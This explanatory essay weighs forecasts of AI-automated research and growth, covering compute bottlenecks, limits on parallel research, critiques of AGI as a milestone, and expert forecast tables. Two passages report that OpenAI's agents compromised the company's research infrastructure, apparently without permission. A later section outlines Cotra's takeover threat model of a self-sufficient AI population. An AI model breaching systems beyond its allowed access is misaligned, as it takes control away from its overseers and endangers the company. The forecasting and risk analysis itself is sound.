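AI companies have not yet run into an obvious limit. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But progress at 1.9 times the old rate is below even the lowest maximum in the table. Computing power also continued to grow, whereas the objection is about what happens when it doesn't. The sceptic's forecast and Davidson's would therefore look much the same at this stage.

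OpenAI has a similar problem interpreting its experiment counts. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. Agents may have made experiments easier to run, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than before. It calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

EconoTimes reports that, in a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median researcher would give up either 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. If both losses are about equally bad, losing a given share of computing power hurts slightly more than losing the same share of staff, which hints that these researchers find computing power scarcer. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may predict poorly how they would manage.

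The need for permission can also limit AI research. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused some training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Judging by chip use, the restriction mainly shifted research to other models.

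Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and different numbers of AI agents, then measure how much progress each team made. That would test how well labour can replace chips in AI research, without relying on figures from factories.

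### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell argues in a July 2026 article that a project can use only so much research effort at once, so a company with plenty of chips might still be unable to use all its AI researchers. He assumes that AI has already fully automated research, so his objection applies only to forecasts of acceleration.

The usual models of automated research have no such limit. In Trammell's model, the limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, anything that helps people or machines divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

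Suppose a company has a million AI researchers, but its tools let only 100,000 of them do useful work at once. Another million would add nothing. Better tools might raise the limit to 200,000, but inventing those tools is also research, so the same limit applies to it.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, training runs consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips can shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions deserve more effort.

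A company also couldn't avoid this by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter (a number that training adjusts) can only be 0 or 1, a model with ten trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

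What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, it never gets in the way, and the usual models are right. Where they predict an explosion of progress, there will be one.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, progress still explodes, but later.
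- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster, but progress won't keep accelerating.

This weakens a common argument for an explosion. Forecasters compare how fast AI algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If the algorithms have improved faster, forecasters infer that AI systems that improve their own algorithms will set off accelerating progress. Trammell agrees that slower improvement in the past would rule out an explosion if other inputs stayed fixed. But faster improvement doesn't guarantee one, because in the past there were never enough researchers for the limit to matter much.

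Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks the limit mainly makes its timing uncertain. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers if each copy became more intelligent or the copies became more varied. At present, copies tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

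His argument would hold even if Davidson were entirely right about computing power. When θ is zero, the formula sets no limit on what extra thinking can achieve, but it assumes the extra thinking is useful.

Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. They would measure how much each group achieved in a fixed period and find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicated work or spent their time coordinating. Then they would improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moved. The fixed period matters because progress on a long project can also slow when easy improvements run out, which would look like a shortage of useful work for the extra agents.

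OpenAI's 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, but without a comparison of this kind nobody can tell how long 1,000 agents would have taken. They might have needed a few more days or several weeks.

NanoGPT may be too easy a test, though. The agents would all know what counted as an improvement, whereas researchers on open-ended projects also have to agree on what to aim for. NanoGPT is also small enough to train quickly, so agents could run many rounds of experiments. The largest models take months to train, and the same number of agents might spend most of that time waiting for a result.

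## Whether a milestone that predicts growth poorly is worth forecasting

Suppose the prediction objection is right, and AI systems learn to do everything scientists do while the economy keeps growing at 2% or 3% a year. A critic could then argue that even a clearly defined milestone isn't worth forecasting unless reaching it has important consequences, and that automating science would have few.

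### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument about AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil.

1. Building the atomic bomb was a real milestone, because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate.
2. AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy, because new general-purpose technologies take decades to spread.
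3. AGI would not suddenly put AI beyond human control, because what AI can do to the world depends on what people let it do.
4. Nobody could be sure that a company had built AGI until long afterwards.
5. Therefore, when a company announces that it has built AGI, businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently.

The claim about slow spread is a version of the prediction objection. Before AI can raise output much, companies have to build useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that growth averaged less than 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable because its growth lasted so long.

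Some newer evidence supports them. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. One AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, while another might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could hand the first agent the tasks it succeeds at, but would have to check everything the second one did.

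The claim about control relies on a distinction between capability, the capacity to solve a given task, and power, the ability to change the world. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both, since it covers proving theorems as well as ordering materials and directing experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can withhold power from AI however capable it becomes, and that companies will have good commercial reasons to keep it under supervision. But people don't always decide how much power AI has. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, presumably without anyone's permission.

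Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions of AGI into three groups to argue that nobody could recognise it. Some definitions depend on AI's effects, which nobody can know until companies have adopted it. Others depend on whether AI thinks like a person, which is very hard to observe. The rest depend on test scores, which developers can raise without making the AI more useful.

To illustrate a definition based on effects, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI can't do a medical researcher's job, whatever its abilities, because people shouldn't and won't let it run large experiments on patients. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking what AI could do if people allowed it. They reply that nobody would know the answer without trying it across the economy, because no test is as messy as real work. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the milestone's exact date, but a laboratory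 could still learn a lot by letting AI run a few real projects.

A forecast can be useful even when an announcement is not, so their conclusion goes too far. A birth doesn't immediately affect the demand for school places, so a town council doesn't need to act that day, but a council that forecasts births can build the school in time. Similarly, if automating drug discovery would eventually create a queue for clinical trials, health officials would want to know years in advance. Slow effects give people more time to prepare, but they still need to know roughly when to start.

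### How much of this applies to automated science

The argument about slow spread is weakest for research inside AI companies. A company that builds a better research system can start using it the same day, without waiting for thousands of other businesses to reorganise. A university biology department would take longer. The argument applies in full to economic growth. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that slow production of new findings holds science back, so they wouldn't expect much even from a machine that produced findings very quickly.

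Recognising the milestone might be just as hard. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observes that people can easily see researchers becoming more productive but can recognise real scientific progress only in retrospect. He was responding to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI had automated. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, let alone automating the whole process or making progress faster.

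He gives software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over any job that someone can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential work in between, which is hard to specify.

However, the claim that no action follows does not apply here. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI. They thought definitions of AGI failed to capture this process. In the 2026 note, Narayanan calls a fully closed loop of this kind arguably "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds".

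Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is a good thing, for a reason that has little to do with growth. As long as AI research needs people for some steps, those people have a chance to notice problems and intervene. If AI research no longer needed anyone, people could lose that chance even if the economy grew no faster.

A regulator would still have to say what counts as a closed loop. Narayanan notes in his talk that "recursive self-improvement" could mean software that automatically tries small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which has existed for years. It could also mean replacing the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Both meanings concern AI research, so neither gives a reason to forecast the automation of chemistry.

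### Forecasting danger instead of growth

Cotra replies more generally that people need different milestones for different purposes. She wants to know whether AI could take over the world. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, one that could survive without people. It suits her purpose because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop running too. The date of the milestone would therefore matter even if growth stayed at 2% until then.

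She also finds the milestone useful long before anyone reaches it. A present-day model that tried to take over would have to make itself less dependent on people, and developers can watch for signs of that. But she warns them not to treat the milestone as a deadline for safety measures, because AI might control the world while still relying on people for physical work.

Davidson tracks abilities because economic figures can lag far behind them. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he warns that economic signs "may only appear long after dangerous capabilities are developed". For example, an AI that could help someone design a virus might exist for years without affecting any country's output. A government that waited for growth to rise before taking precautions would act too late.

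Davidson also gives a less persuasive reason, which is that capabilities are easier to forecast than AI's impact, though he thinks the impact is probably more important. That makes sense if the capabilities are themselves dangerous. But for someone who wants to know about growth, an easier forecast is little help if it predicts growth poorly. Davidson does forecast growth too, and one of his measures is the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

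Chad Jones (2026) suggests that bottlenecks might delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its risks forward, because strengthening a single weak link does little for the economy, while breaking one can do enormous damage.

Disrupting a task can lower output much more than improving it raises output. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them of one half. If AI became infinitely good at one task and nothing else changed, output would rise by 11%. If an attack cut one task to a tenth of its normal level, output would fall by 47%. If the attack stopped that task completely, output would fall to zero.

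Jones's example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The criminal doesn't need an AI that can do everything scientists do, so the example is a better argument for forecasting when AI will acquire particular dangerous skills than for forecasting PASTA, which might come much later. Attackers face bottlenecks too, and defenders can use similar AI to find and repair weaknesses, so the risks won't necessarily arrive first.

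Growth also leaves out some benefits. Conversable Economist notes that people discussing AI talk far more about jobs and output than about health. Faster progress against cancer would be worth a great deal even if it barely changed GDP. But anyone who forecasts better health from automated science still has to account for slow clinical trials, so forecasting health instead of growth doesn't always avoid the bottleneck.

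### What is left for growth forecasts

These replies show that some milestones are worth forecasting because of the dangers they bring. But the replies don't make a science-automation milestone better at predicting growth, and a forecaster can't use them to defend a claim that PASTA will double the economy every year.

Even so, a milestone that predicts growth poorly can be useful for forecasting it. Most athletes who qualify for the Olympics don't win a medal, so qualifying is a poor predictor of winning. But it is useful for a forecaster to know who qualified, because nobody wins without qualifying. Similarly, explosive growth might be unlikely after AI automates science, but far more likely than if AI never does.

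The comparison isn't exact, because in Benjamin Jones's model research can go many times as fast while people still do a tenth of their old tasks. But the milestone's relevance to growth depends on whether fast growth is more likely with it than without it. A critic who shows only that fast growth is unlikely even with the milestone has not shown that the milestone is irrelevant.

### Splitting the forecast into three questions

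A forecaster can make these chances explicit by asking three questions:

- When will AI be able to do the work?
- If it can, how many times faster will research go?
- If research goes that much faster, how fast will the economy grow?

The answers combine as follows:

P(G) = P(C) × [the sum, over each possible m, of P(m | C) × P(G | C, m)] + P(not C) × P(G | not C)

G is fast growth by some date, C is the arrival of the capability, and m is the research speed multiple. The vertical line means "given". The third question is conditional on both C and m because AI that can do scientists' work can probably do a lot of other work, which would raise output even if research went no faster.

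The probabilities in this example are invented. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, want to know whether the world economy will grow by at least 10% in at least one year before 2050. They disagree about when AI will be able to do all of scientists' work and about how much that would speed up research.

| Invented probability | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all of scientists' work by 2040 | 60% | 25% |
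| If so, research goes less than 2 times as fast | 40% | 10% |
| If so, research goes 2 to 10 times as fast | 45% | 40% |
| If so, research goes more than 10 times as fast | 15% | 50% |

They agree about the economy. If AI can do the work by 2040, they put the chance of 10% growth at 2% for the lowest range of research speeds, 10% for the middle range and 40% for the highest. If it can't, they put the chance at 1%.

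Ana puts the chance of fast growth if the capability arrives at (0.40 × 0.02) + (0.45 × 0.10) + (0.15 × 0.40), or about 11%. Multiplying by her 60% probability that it arrives gives 6.8%, and the chance of fast growth without it adds 0.4%, so her final forecast is about 7%. Ben puts the chance of fast growth given the capability much higher, at 24%, but he thinks the capability is much less likely to arrive in time, so his final forecast is also about 7%.

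If Ana and Ben published only their growth forecasts, they would seem to agree. But if they learned that AI would be able to do the work by 2040, Ana would raise her forecast to 11% and Ben would raise his to 24%. Evidence about slow experiments would matter more to Ben, who assumes they won't be much of an obstacle.

Ana's figures also show that a poor predictor can be informative. She gives fast growth only about a one-in-nine chance if the milestone is reached, but that is 11 times the chance she gives it if the milestone is not reached.

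Forecasters have already tried questions of this kind. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute described hypothetical AI test results to eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change if AI achieved those results. Eighteen people are too few to settle much, but the survey shows that forecasters can predict the effects of such results without first agreeing on when AI will achieve them.

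### What forecasters predicted in 2026

The most precisely worded forecast came from a panel that the institute surveyed between April 20 and May 11. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel had to estimate the chance that more than half of its members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

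- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

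The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%, because they also left a 20% chance that it won't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% at some point between 2050 and 2065.

This definition includes many skills outside science, so an AI could do all the desk work in every laboratory and still fail to qualify because it was a mediocre negotiator. It also leaves out some skills that science requires, such as handling laboratory mice.

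In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. By 2030, he expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, since he thinks AI research also consists mostly of well-defined problems with measurable success.

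The second prediction depends on AI research becoming many times faster. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that present AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he says, but can't edit his videos. He expects automated AI research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. If a chip shortage prevented that, his first prediction could still come true while the second failed.

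Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about that acceleration. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In the debate, Erdil gives 10–20% over the next three years and describes AI improving itself on a fixed supply of chips, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speedup. Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, but Patel's summary does not define the term, which could mean all office work or also include manual work such as plumbing.

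Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, forecast growth directly. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% more reasonable, which would still be a huge change. They contrast this with Amodei's suggestion that AI could push growth to 10–15%.

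| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
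| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Moll and Imas | Growth above 10% a year | Extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years |

Someone could accept both of Patel's dates and still agree with Moll and Imas about growth. Erdil's two estimates are also compatible, because full automation could arrive around 2040 even if there is no intelligence explosion in the next few years.

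The gap between Patel's 2030 and the panel's 2050 is harder to explain by differences in definition. The panel's event includes conditions that could delay it, such as the limit on cost and the need for the panel to agree. But Patel's AI would have to match the best expert in every field, which is a higher standard than beating a professional at the 90th percentile. So Patel and the panel probably disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered four months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Patel cites as evidence.

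The institute also asked about AI's impact separately, using a scale that ranks technologies by how much they change society. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many of the experts think AI could transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.
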